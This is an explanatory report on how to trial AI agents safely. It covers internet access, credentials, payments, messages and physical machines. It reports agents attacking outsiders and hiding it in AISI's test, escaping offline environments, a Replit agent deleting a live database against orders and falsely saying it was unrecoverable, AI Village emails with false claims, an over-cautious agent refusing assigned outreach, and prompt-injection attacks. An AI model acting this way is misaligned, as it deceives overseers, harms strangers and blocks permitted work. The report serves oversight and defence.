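Supervisors need to know what to look for. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if no outside party is affected. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident. NSA (2026) uses a narrower description in its announcement, which refers to actions "with real-world impacts". The full definition allows earlier warning. When OpenAI's agents first got around their internet restrictions in May, they had not yet attacked an outside company, but this would probably have counted as an incident under the full definition. A company that waited for harm to outsiders before responding would have lost more than six weeks.

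NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations agree on warning signs and severity scores beforehand, write down how they will respond to particular situations, and automate enforcement. The agencies also recommend building ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly, and holding drills that cover detection, response and recovery. A drill can show how long it takes to stop an agent, including the time to reach someone with authority to order the stop. Organisations are also advised to set up a channel for reports from outsiders, who may notice an intrusion before the testers do.

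Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain a model under test. This advice conflicts with the practice Painter described to Congress, and it does not reduce the volume of records. Experts told Johnson that a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI monitoring works best. For example, software could read everything and block clear violations, while people investigate the serious alerts and decide whether the trial can resume.

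Deciding to resume a run needs as much care as deciding to stop it. The agencies recommend that organisations verify and strengthen containment before resuming, and that senior executives hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart. OpenAI's July restart shows why both matter, because the leaders in charge did not know about the agents' message board. OpenAI has since clarified its rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

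## Code execution with internet access granted on purpose

Some testers deliberately give agents internet access. AISI did so routinely in its cybersecurity tests until July 2026, when agents used the connection to target people who had nothing to do with the test. The incident sharpened the dispute over whether capability tests need the internet. The answer depends partly on the kind of connection, because there are several options between a machine with no connection and the open internet.

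### From a sealed machine to the open internet

| Network access | What the test gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed machine | Runs are easy to repeat | Nothing outside, unless a barrier fails |
| Local copies of packages | The agent can install common software | The server that holds the copies may offer a way out |
| Recorded pages | The agent can search and read, and every run sees the same web | As with local packages |
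| Read-only browsing | Current pages, including ones nobody thought to save | Leaked data, overloaded sites |
| Allowlist | A few live services work in full | Misuse of anything the permitted sites allow, including posting |
| Filtered connections | Some functions of a live site work and others do not | Harmful requests that the filter mistakes for harmless ones |
| Full access | Everything an attacker could use online | Attacks on strangers, fraud, deceptive messages |

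Testers can fill a local library of packages before a run starts, so that the agent can install ordinary tools without going through a service that is connected to the internet, as Artifactory was at OpenAI. The drawback is that the library contains only the packages the testers thought to include.

Recorded pages let an agent read the web without a live connection, just as local packages let it install software without one. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored version of the web, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. However, an agent can't open an account on a recorded site or learn how the real site would handle a form it submitted. It may also be able to tell from a missing page that it isn't using the real web.

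Live read-only browsing fills those gaps in the collection, but something outside the agent has to enforce the read-only limit. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real web forms and worked around sites' restrictions during tests and internal use at Anthropic. An agent that only reads can still leak data, and it can slow down a small site by requesting too many pages.

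An allowlist doesn't work well for GitHub, a widely used code-sharing site, because an agent that can download tools there can also open an account and write to strangers. The most serious actions in AISI's incident took place largely on GitHub, so an allowlist that included the site would not have prevented them. A filter could have allowed downloads while blocking sign-ins and posts. Filters take more work to build and can misjudge requests, so it helps to combine one with an allowlist, so that it only has to handle requests to a few sites.

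### What happened at AISI

In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total, and asked each agent to find a protected piece of data. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute connected the agents to the internet because it wanted to match what a capable human attacker could do and because the agents had to download tools for the task. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to match such an attacker. A local software repository could have supplied most of the tools, so only the wish to match an attacker could justify an open connection.

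In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test's intended scope.

| | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to a few connected lines of activity, and the most serious came from a single Mythos 5 run. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

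In the worst run, Mythos 5 chose an open-source project that it seems to have mistakenly linked to its task. The project's maintainers had no part in the test. The agent sent them a proposed change containing malicious code, then emails and files from people who did not exist. It also used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and endorse the change. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, and timed the fake reviewer's support to seem uncoordinated. A maintainer refused the change.

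A suspicious member of the public had meanwhile run the code in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access, according to a diagram from the technical report that Willison (2026) describes. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but this defines harm narrowly, since the agent deceived people and took up their time, and GitHub and AISI had to remove what it left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI also concedes that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

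The out-of-scope activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed until the morning of 28 July, when AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The testers started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious proposal, and ended every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor built to follow the test as it ran. An agent that had not used Tor might have continued for longer.

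### Faulty prompts and missing prohibitions

AISI had given some of the agents the wrong task prompt, which led them to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. According to a reader's summary of the technical report, posted under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, some runs on the harder range came with the other range's instructions. AISI thinks that tasks which look nearly impossible push models towards solutions that break the rules, as they seem to have done at OpenAI. But some agents behaved the same way with the right prompts, so the wrong ones cannot be the whole cause.

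The agents also had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to the technical report, as quoted in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI explains that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The prompt did tell them not to give up if their first approach failed, and to try different methods and tools.

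Bruce Schneier, a security expert who read the published prompt, concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had left the network open and disabled the classifiers. Both are right that the setup made problems likely. But the loophole explanation doesn't account for Mythos 5's efforts to conceal what it was doing, which would have been pointless if it had believed everyone involved was part of a permitted exercise. It might also have thought it was in a simulation and concealed its actions because a realistic attacker would.

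AISI's researchers later rebuilt the test as a simulation to try to separate these explanations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

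This weakens the excuse that the model mistook real people for simulated ones. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. By the same advice, testers should not dismiss GPT-6 Astra's attacks in AISI's simulated tests just because the model wrote that its targets might be fake.

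In separate investigations, AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from models recognizing that they are being tested. If it comes from the latter, it might not carry over to a real internet connection.

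### Does a capability test need the internet?

The argument for granting internet access in a capability test is that the attackers the test is meant to represent would have it. Someone who wants to break into a company can read manuals, download tools, rent servers and write to employees, and can let a model do the same. If an agent tested offline fails only because it could not find a manual, the developer may release a model that would succeed with internet access. That mistake can be worse than a false alarm, especially with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it after release.

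After Claude Mythos Preview's results in the spring, AISI wrote that evaluations must evolve because attackers can "provide network access to models". It proposed adding active defenders and incident response to its ranges. An agent can face both in a sealed network, so attackers' ability to give models network access is not in itself a reason to connect a test to the internet.

Testers can provide most of what an attacker gets by reading online through local packages, recorded pages or read-only browsing. Write access matters when an attack goes through other people's services or the people themselves. Testers can imitate many of those services and recruit people who agree to receive an agent's messages. For example, a test of whether an agent can trick a software maintainer could use a maintainer who has agreed to take part and a project that the testers own.

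The remaining advantage of live access is that an agent can find tools the testers had not heard of and so could not include in a library. A good attacker may succeed by finding such a tool. Read-only access would provide much of this advantage. The case for letting an agent write to arbitrary sites is much weaker, because the added realism depends on outsiders who have not agreed to take part.

Live access can also make a score too high. If someone has published the solution to a challenge, an agent can look it up, and the test then measures its ability to search. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating and says such reviews also catch ordinary faults in tools and tasks. A review of the first few transcripts might have caught AISI's wrong prompts.

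Evaluators could directly measure how much a connection adds by running the same range with recorded pages and with live ones, then comparing the scores. In the AISI incident, the agents' outside activity seems to have added nothing to their scores. According to the reader's summary under Schneier's post, Mythos 5 did not capture the flag in any run where it went out of scope.

AISI did learn something about propensity from the incident. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called it the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. A supporter of live access could argue that a sealed test would have missed this. Järviniemi and colleagues later reproduced the attacks in simulation, without involving strangers, but by then they knew what to look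 for. Testers who want to discover unexpected behaviour would do better to give a sealed environment more places where an agent can misbehave, such as imitation code-sharing sites and mailboxes, than to rely on strangers to reveal it.

### Sealed by default

AISI concluded that it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. On 1 October, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it announced that it could resume most of its work. By then, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Testers must now justify internet access each time. This brought the cybersecurity tests into line with all of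 AISI's other evaluations, which already used detailed network controls.

In a later post, AISI (2026) said that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. An environment that gives an agent full internet access can hardly meet this standard. One with filtered access might, if the filter blocks everything that could hurt someone outside the trial.

Anthropic reached a similar position. Its August rules for outside testers make sealed tests the default but allow exceptions if Anthropic and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. AISI's July setup would not have met that condition because it was three days too slow. Monitoring built for the purpose would do better, but even a classifier that misses only a small share of violations is a weak basis for an exception when a single message can do the harm.

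In October, after finding the web forms that Claude had submitted, Anthropic cut internet access for all its own tests until it can guarantee control of its agents, as Europa Press reported in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). The cutoff covered more than hacking tests, so the concern had spread to agents doing ordinary work on the web.

OpenAI followed later that month. It cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). It also had its strongest models attack the new offline environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI then resumed training with stronger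 defences. Daniela Ginzburg (2026) reported for the Israeli news site ynet that the company concedes it cannot yet disconnect its infrastructure from the internet completely. "Offline" here means that the agent has no intended route to the internet, and testers still have to look for unintended ones.

Much of the evidence behind these decisions comes from the organisations involved. AISI, which ran the July test, and Anthropic, which trained the model, published separate investigations on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine Mythos 5 runs and notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts relating to the company's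 own incidents, including some from outside the period when the incidents happened.

In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations. This makes it less likely that such incidents are common wherever agents are tested, though an initial scan can miss cases, as Anthropic's first search did.

### Testing on a network whose owner agrees

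An agent can work on a real network without involving unwilling strangers if the network's owner takes part in the trial. The ARTEMIS study of 2025 compared ten professional security testers with six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a new scaffold that divides the work among several agents. All of them attempted the same job on the working network of a large university, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections.

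The rules defined which parts of the network were in scope and gave each participant an account with a student's permissions. The university's IT staff knew about the trial, and the researchers watched the agents and could stop them. If an agent had damaged a machine, the people responsible for that machine would have known whom to call. The maintainers in AISI's incident, by contrast, did not know they were dealing with a test of an AI agent.

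ARTEMIS found nine valid weaknesses and finished ahead of nine of the ten professionals. About 82% of its reports were valid, and one version cost $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. The network was also messier than a cyber range. On one outdated server, ARTEMIS found a weakness that the professionals missed because their browsers could not load the server's page.

The defence in the trial was still unrealistic because the IT staff let through some suspicious activity that they would normally have interrupted. The results therefore show what the agents could find when nobody was trying to stop them. AISI's ranges have the same limitation, so using a real network does not by itself make the defence realistic. Letting the staff respond as usual would help, but if they cut off an agent on the first day, the trial would reveal little about the rest of the network.

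The owner's permission also covers only the owner's systems. The security company Sophos points out that authorising a model to attack a target "does not bound where it goes", and that an agent testing a company's defences may go after the company's suppliers. Live monitoring may have been enough for the models of 2025. Given how Mythos 5 behaved, organisers of a similar trial should also block connections that leave the owner's network, and check that the agent cannot use the owner's email system to get around the block.

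### Credentials and the Replit deletion

Restricting an agent's network access does little when the agent already has credentials for something valuable. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a programming agent from Replit, whose service lets people build applications by describing them. More than a week in, the agent deleted his application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission.

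The agent then reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and got it back. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover. A trial's organisers should therefore know how to restore the data themselves and have practised doing it.

The agent deleted the data through a connection that it needed for its work and that allowed it to delete as well as read and write. It did not break into anything or contact a stranger. Cutting off the internet would not have prevented the deletion, and even a perfect allowlist would have included the database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and said that the company would separate development databases from live ones automatically. An agent working on a development copy can delete all of it without affecting the real records.

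In the AISI incident, by contrast, AISI had not given its agents GitHub accounts, but they could create their own over an open internet connection. Withholding credentials therefore protects outside services only if the network also stops agents from creating accounts.

Australia's cybersecurity agency published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026 as guidance for tests in which agents have code execution, credentials or network access. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that testers can revoke quickly. Short-lived credentials help against a stolen password or a program that keeps running after the trial. They would not have saved Lemkin's database, because an agent can delete a database within seconds of receiving a valid key. Preventing that requires a key that does not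 permit deletion.

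## Payments and messages to real people

An organiser can give an agent a payment card with limits that the agent cannot change. The card's issuer declines purchases that break the limits, and if a bad purchase gets through, the organiser usually bears the loss and can often get a refund. The sender of an email can apologise for it but cannot take it back, and the recipient may never have agreed to take part in a trial. An agent may therefore be ready to spend small sums without approval well before it is ready to write to strangers without approval.

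### Limits on spending

The safest way to test an agent's handling of payments is to use a payment company's test mode. The agent goes through a checkout using a made-up card number that the payment service recognises. The service returns a realistic approval or refusal but moves no money. This shows whether the agent chooses the right product and amount. Test mode works only on a checkout that the organisers control, because an outside seller won't accept a test card.

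The organisers can create a single-use card for each real purchase. Suppose the online shop's agent requests a $60 purchase to replace a lost parcel. An employee approves it, and the card company issues a number that works once, at one seller, for up to $60. After that, neither a website that stored the number nor a thief can charge it again.

A card that the agent uses repeatedly needs both a per-purchase cap and a daily cap. The per-purchase cap limits the damage from one mistake, and the daily cap limits how much the agent can spend by splitting a large order into several small ones. The possible loss still grows with every day of the trial, so the organisers should load the card with only as much as they are willing to lose. They can also restrict the card to an allowlist of merchants, which works well for a specialist supplier but restricts little if the merchant is an online marketplace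 that sells almost everything.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records what the customer asked the agent to buy, which these limits do not. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed instructions. If the customer is present, the agent fills a cart and the customer signs a mandate listing the exact items and price. A customer who will be away can sign one in advance, for example allowing the agent to buy one pair of running shoes for under $120 before Friday. Another mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part. Changing a signed mandate invalidates the signature, so an agent cannot raise its price limit undetected, and in a dispute everyone can compare the purchase with what the customer signed.

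Mastercard and Visa announced their own schemes, Agent Pay and Intelligent Commerce, in April 2025. Both give the agent a token instead of the card number, so the customer can limit or cancel the agent's access without replacing the card.

Mandates and tokens help establish who authorised a purchase, but an agent with valid authority to buy supplies can still buy far too many. The best evidence on how agents handle money comes from several agents that have run small shops.

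### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the company's chat system. The customers paid real money, but Claudius's messages stayed within the two companies. The email tool Anthropic gave it could not send real emails, and Andon Labs' staff answered as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

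The shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. It bought metal cubes that employees had asked for and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave some items away. For a time, it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. A spending cap would not have caught that mistake, because it affected incoming payments.

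Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It could browse suppliers' websites but had no way to pay them, so a person checked every purchase. The business now rarely had a week with a loss.

Anthropic considers the required procedures among the most effective changes. However, IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed together, so the trial could not isolate the effect of any one change. Customers' behavior had also changed, since employees had begun to tire of asking for deals.

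A second agent, acting as Claudius's manager, helped less than the company had hoped. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. An agent like this would be a poor choice to approve another agent's payments.

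Some of the worst decisions involved no payment. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. An agent can commit its owner to spending money by sending a message, so someone needs to approve its promises as well as its purchases.

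Anthropic then lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom to test the agent with less familiar customers. The journalists persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

Before the first phase, Andon Labs had built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business. In the early 2025 paper that introduced it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than a human participant, but every model failed in some runs and rarely recovered. Claudius had a similar failure in the real shop, but it recovered. It had claimed to have visited the Simpsons' home address to sign a contract, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer.

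Vending-Bench was much less useful for predicting the haggling. Its simulated customers bought amounts set by a formula based on price, so none of them could ask for a discount or claim that a colleague had already received one. Recruited customers could have exposed the agent's weakness to haggling without a real shop, as they did for the simulated service agents in τ-bench.

### Shops open to the public

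In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. Moneywise reports that Luna has a budget of $100,000 and access to a credit card, but the company's staff approve significant purchases. Luna still ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the shop was losing money fast by September.

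Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, about $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 in roughly its first month. Some of that spending was on setup, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it ordered 120 eggs too, although the café had no stove.

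Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona's earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model could process at one time. If so, each order might have looked reasonable by itself, and an employee approving them one by one could have missed the problem. Software that compares each order with the stock and recent purchases would be more likely to catch it.

The café's sales remained poor. In November 2026, it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and running the model often cost at least as much as the day's revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

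A budget limits what such a trial can cost its organisers, but not what the agent does to the people it deals with. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. A human manager might well have done the same, but someone had to remind Luna of the policy it had written itself, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. *An AI started and employed an entire store with $100,000*, from the news aggregator AllMind, reports that Luna was also slow to tell job applicants that it was an AI.

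*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Andon Labs' latest trial, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, an email account and $1,000, so Andon Labs was risking $15,000 in starting capital. The agents could spend without human help, but they could not contact strangers who had not approached them first. They also had to make refunds easy.

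All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per business, after spending $65 on advertising and selling nothing. IntuitionLabs notes that some models build up substantial wealth over a year in simulation, but the comparison is rough because few new businesses make a profit in 77 hours. The ranking also favors agents that do very little, so Astra's position reflects its caution with money more than its ability to run a business.

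### Limits on messages

In draft-only mode, the agent writes a message and a person sends it. With a held outbox, the agent sends the message as normal, but the mail system queues it until a person approves it. Both let the organisers read the agent's messages before the recipients do. The held outbox also records how many messages the agent would have sent, and when. Both depend on somebody reading the messages properly, so approval fatigue weakens them as it does other permission requests.

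The email company Nylas, which sells accounts for agents, suggests a third option called a dry run. The agent's software prepares the full message but returns the list of recipients instead of sending it. Nylas' *Restrict AI agent email recipients* recommends logging at least 14 days of these attempts and checking the recipients by hand. If the agent would have written to the wrong person even once, Nylas considers it unready. The number of messages matters more than the number of days, since an agent that writes three emails a day produces only 42 in a fortnight. A dry run also cannot show how recipients react or test how the agent handles their replies.

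Once an agent can send real messages, a recipient allowlist limits who can receive them. Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) describes a service that rejects a message to a blocked address before it leaves the system, whatever the agent's instructions. If the list permits a whole company's addresses, the agent can still write to the wrong person there. The online shop cannot list its customers in advance, but it can let the agent reply only to someone who has written in about an order, and only at the address on that order.

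Nylas advises setting a daily cap on messages before any other control, in case the agent gets stuck in a loop. MailChannels, another email company, warns that two agents can also keep answering each other. A cap of 20 emails a day limits the number of messages in the exposure estimate, but the agent could still send all 20 to one customer, so the shop also needs a cap per recipient.

A message should also disclose that an AI wrote it and give the address of someone who can handle complaints. The recipient can then judge how much to trust the message and whether to answer. The organisers of the AI Village found that disclosure does not make an unwanted message welcome.

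### The AI Village emails

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents pursue goals together on computers connected to the internet. Sage, a non-profit, has run it every weekday since April 2025. Each agent has a Google account with working email, because Sage wants to see how well agents handle real tasks such as organising an event.

In the autumn of 2025, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the emails contained false claims. The charity Heifer International turned down a tool the agents had built to check people's eligibility for benefits. One agent told the others that the refusal was "social proof", and the agents later claimed in emails that Heifer had validated or adopted the tool.

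The agents had invented most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. The organisers had no safeguard to limit how many got through, and a more capable agent would have found the right addresses.

In December, the organisers asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a log with a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. It found his address through a little-known GitHub feature that reveals the email address behind a code change.

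Pike was furious, even though the email named Claude as its author and a notice at the bottom stated that he was interacting with an AI system. Other programmers complained too, including Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, who replied "Stop."

In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) argued that the agents' mistakes mattered less than the decision to let them write to strangers without human review. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, answered that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but conceded that he should have changed the agents' instructions sooner. He may be right about the time, since most people can delete an email in seconds. But the organisers had not asked the recipients, and had underestimated how much they would mind.

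On 26 December, the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents started preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead, and within 40 minutes the organisers had banned those too. A rule that covers only email leaves an agent many other ways to reach strangers.

The project later adopted a form of held outbox. Before contacting a person or posting on a site meant for people, an agent must submit the recipient and the text for approval. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the organisers approve a message only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient, because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents don't need approval to answer people who wrote to them or to contact AI agents outside the project.

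This outbox relies on the agents' cooperation. If the organisers refuse a request, the agent receives an instruction not to send the message, but it could still send it from its email account. Willison first thought that disabling the accounts would be better than an instruction, then realised that an agent with an open browser could register for free email elsewhere. A dependable outbox therefore also needs a network filter.

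The newest agents are too cautious instead. In August 2026, AI Village reported that agents running GPT-5.6 were limiting their outreach more strictly than the organisers required. One filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, even though its assigned goal was to contact other AI agents. This caution protects strangers, but when an agent sends few or no messages, supervisors learn little about whether it would write good ones.

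### Why reading an inbox is risky

An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can't send email, but it is still exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text the agent reads. Anyone who knows the address can send such text without a password, and a language model does not reliably separate the information it should read from the instructions it should follow. MailChannels gives the example of a supplier's invoice with a line asking the reader to forward the message and its attachments to an outside address. An agent that can also send data out has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

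Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive trial of agents in this position, reported in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access on isolated virtual machines. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. Because the attackers were volunteers, the agents could receive realistic malicious messages with little risk to outsiders.

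Some agents disclosed private information in response to ordinary-sounding requests. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent, said he was short of time and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent gave him 124 records with senders and subjects, then the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number that the researchers had planted in an email, but disclosed it when someone asked for the whole message.

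In one attack, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in certain ways. When reminded of the date, the agent followed the new instructions and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. An organiser who approves a document for an agent to read should save a copy, since the original may change.

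A false identity also gave an attacker control of outgoing mail. One agent noticed when a researcher changed her display name to match its owner's, but fell for the same trick in a new private conversation, where it had no record of the earlier attempt. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used this method to make the agent email a made-up accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list. Recipients were asking about it within minutes. Holding outgoing mail for approval would have stopped the email, provided the approver was someone other than the supposed owner in the chat.

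The agents resisted many cruder attacks. One recognised malicious instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and ignored more than 14 variations of a fake administrator command. The successful attacks mostly looked like normal requests, which suggests that testing only obvious attacks would make an agent seem safer than it is. Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses and did not estimate how often attacks succeed.

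The trial also shows why supervisors should check the mail server's records instead of relying on an agent's report. A researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret, but the agent had no tool for deleting mail. It reset its own email program instead, lost access to its mail, and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox.

Claude for Chrome lets Claude read and act on websites in a user's browser, including an email account the user has logged in to. Anthropic began a pilot with 1,000 paying subscribers in August 2025 to find attacks that its own tests had missed. Those tests comprised 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email contained instructions to delete the user's messages for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking.

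The safeguards included permissions for each website and asking the user to confirm risky actions such as making a purchase. They reduced the attacks' success rate to 11.2%. By November 2025, Anthropic was reporting a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, though on a different set of attacks. The company said even 1% was a meaningful risk.

Attackers can send many emails at almost no cost. If each planted email independently had an 11.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 70%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 10% for ten emails and 63% for 100. Organisers should therefore expect an attack to succeed eventually and limit what it could achieve.

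A trial can begin with copies of selected emails in a separate account, where the agent can write drafts but not send them. When the trial moves to live mail, letting the agent reply only to the sender stops it from emailing anyone else, but if the sender is an attacker, any private information in the reply goes to them. A shop can limit the damage by letting its agent see only the order of the customer it is answering.

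## Machines that move: self-driving cars, robots and laboratory equipment

An agent that steers a car or moves a robot arm can injure someone before a supervisor reacts, and an injury, unlike a mistaken payment, cannot be reversed. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels 29 metres every second and needs roughly 60 metres to stop under hard braking. If a remote supervisor takes two seconds to respond, the car covers 58 metres before it begins to slow down, so nobody could approve each steering movement at that speed.

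The exposure estimate for software agents assumes that the harm ends soon after somebody stops the agent, but a car that stops in a freeway lane or on a railway line creates a new hazard. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. Companies must also report every month on driverless cars that got stuck in a traffic lane, including whether the car was on rail tracks, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other.

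Stopping laboratory equipment suddenly can also be dangerous. Cutting the power might make a robot arm drop a flask, or stop the pump that cools a chemical reaction. Organisers therefore need to work out beforehand how to stop each machine safely at each stage of its work.

Self-driving cars are the most developed example of a staged trial with physical machines. Companies test them first in simulation, then on closed tracks, then on public roads with a safety driver, and then without one, before charging passengers for rides.

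### The operating domain

A car's operating domain is the conditions in which its maker has designed it to drive itself, such as road types, speeds, weather and hours. It limits a car much as access limits a software agent. In 2018, California gave Waymo, an Alphabet company, the state's first permit to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of 65 miles per hour, by day and night.

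California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the maker of a driverless car to certify, before the public can use it, that the car cannot drive itself in areas outside its domain. The rule therefore requires a barrier rather than just an instruction to the car.

A self-driving car's boundaries are much easier to enforce when software can check the car's position against a map, as it can to keep the car out of a city. But a map does not show fog, or a construction closure that began an hour ago, so the car has to recognise these itself. If it fails to, it will keep driving where it should not. Limits on software agents differ in the same way, because an allowlist works whatever the agent believes, but an instruction depends on the agent recognising that it applies.

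### Simulators and tracks

A developer can put a simulated car through thousands of near-collisions without risk to anyone, changing the rain or the speed of a cyclist each time. The results apply to real roads only if the simulator reproduces the behaviour of tyres, sensors and other people well enough.

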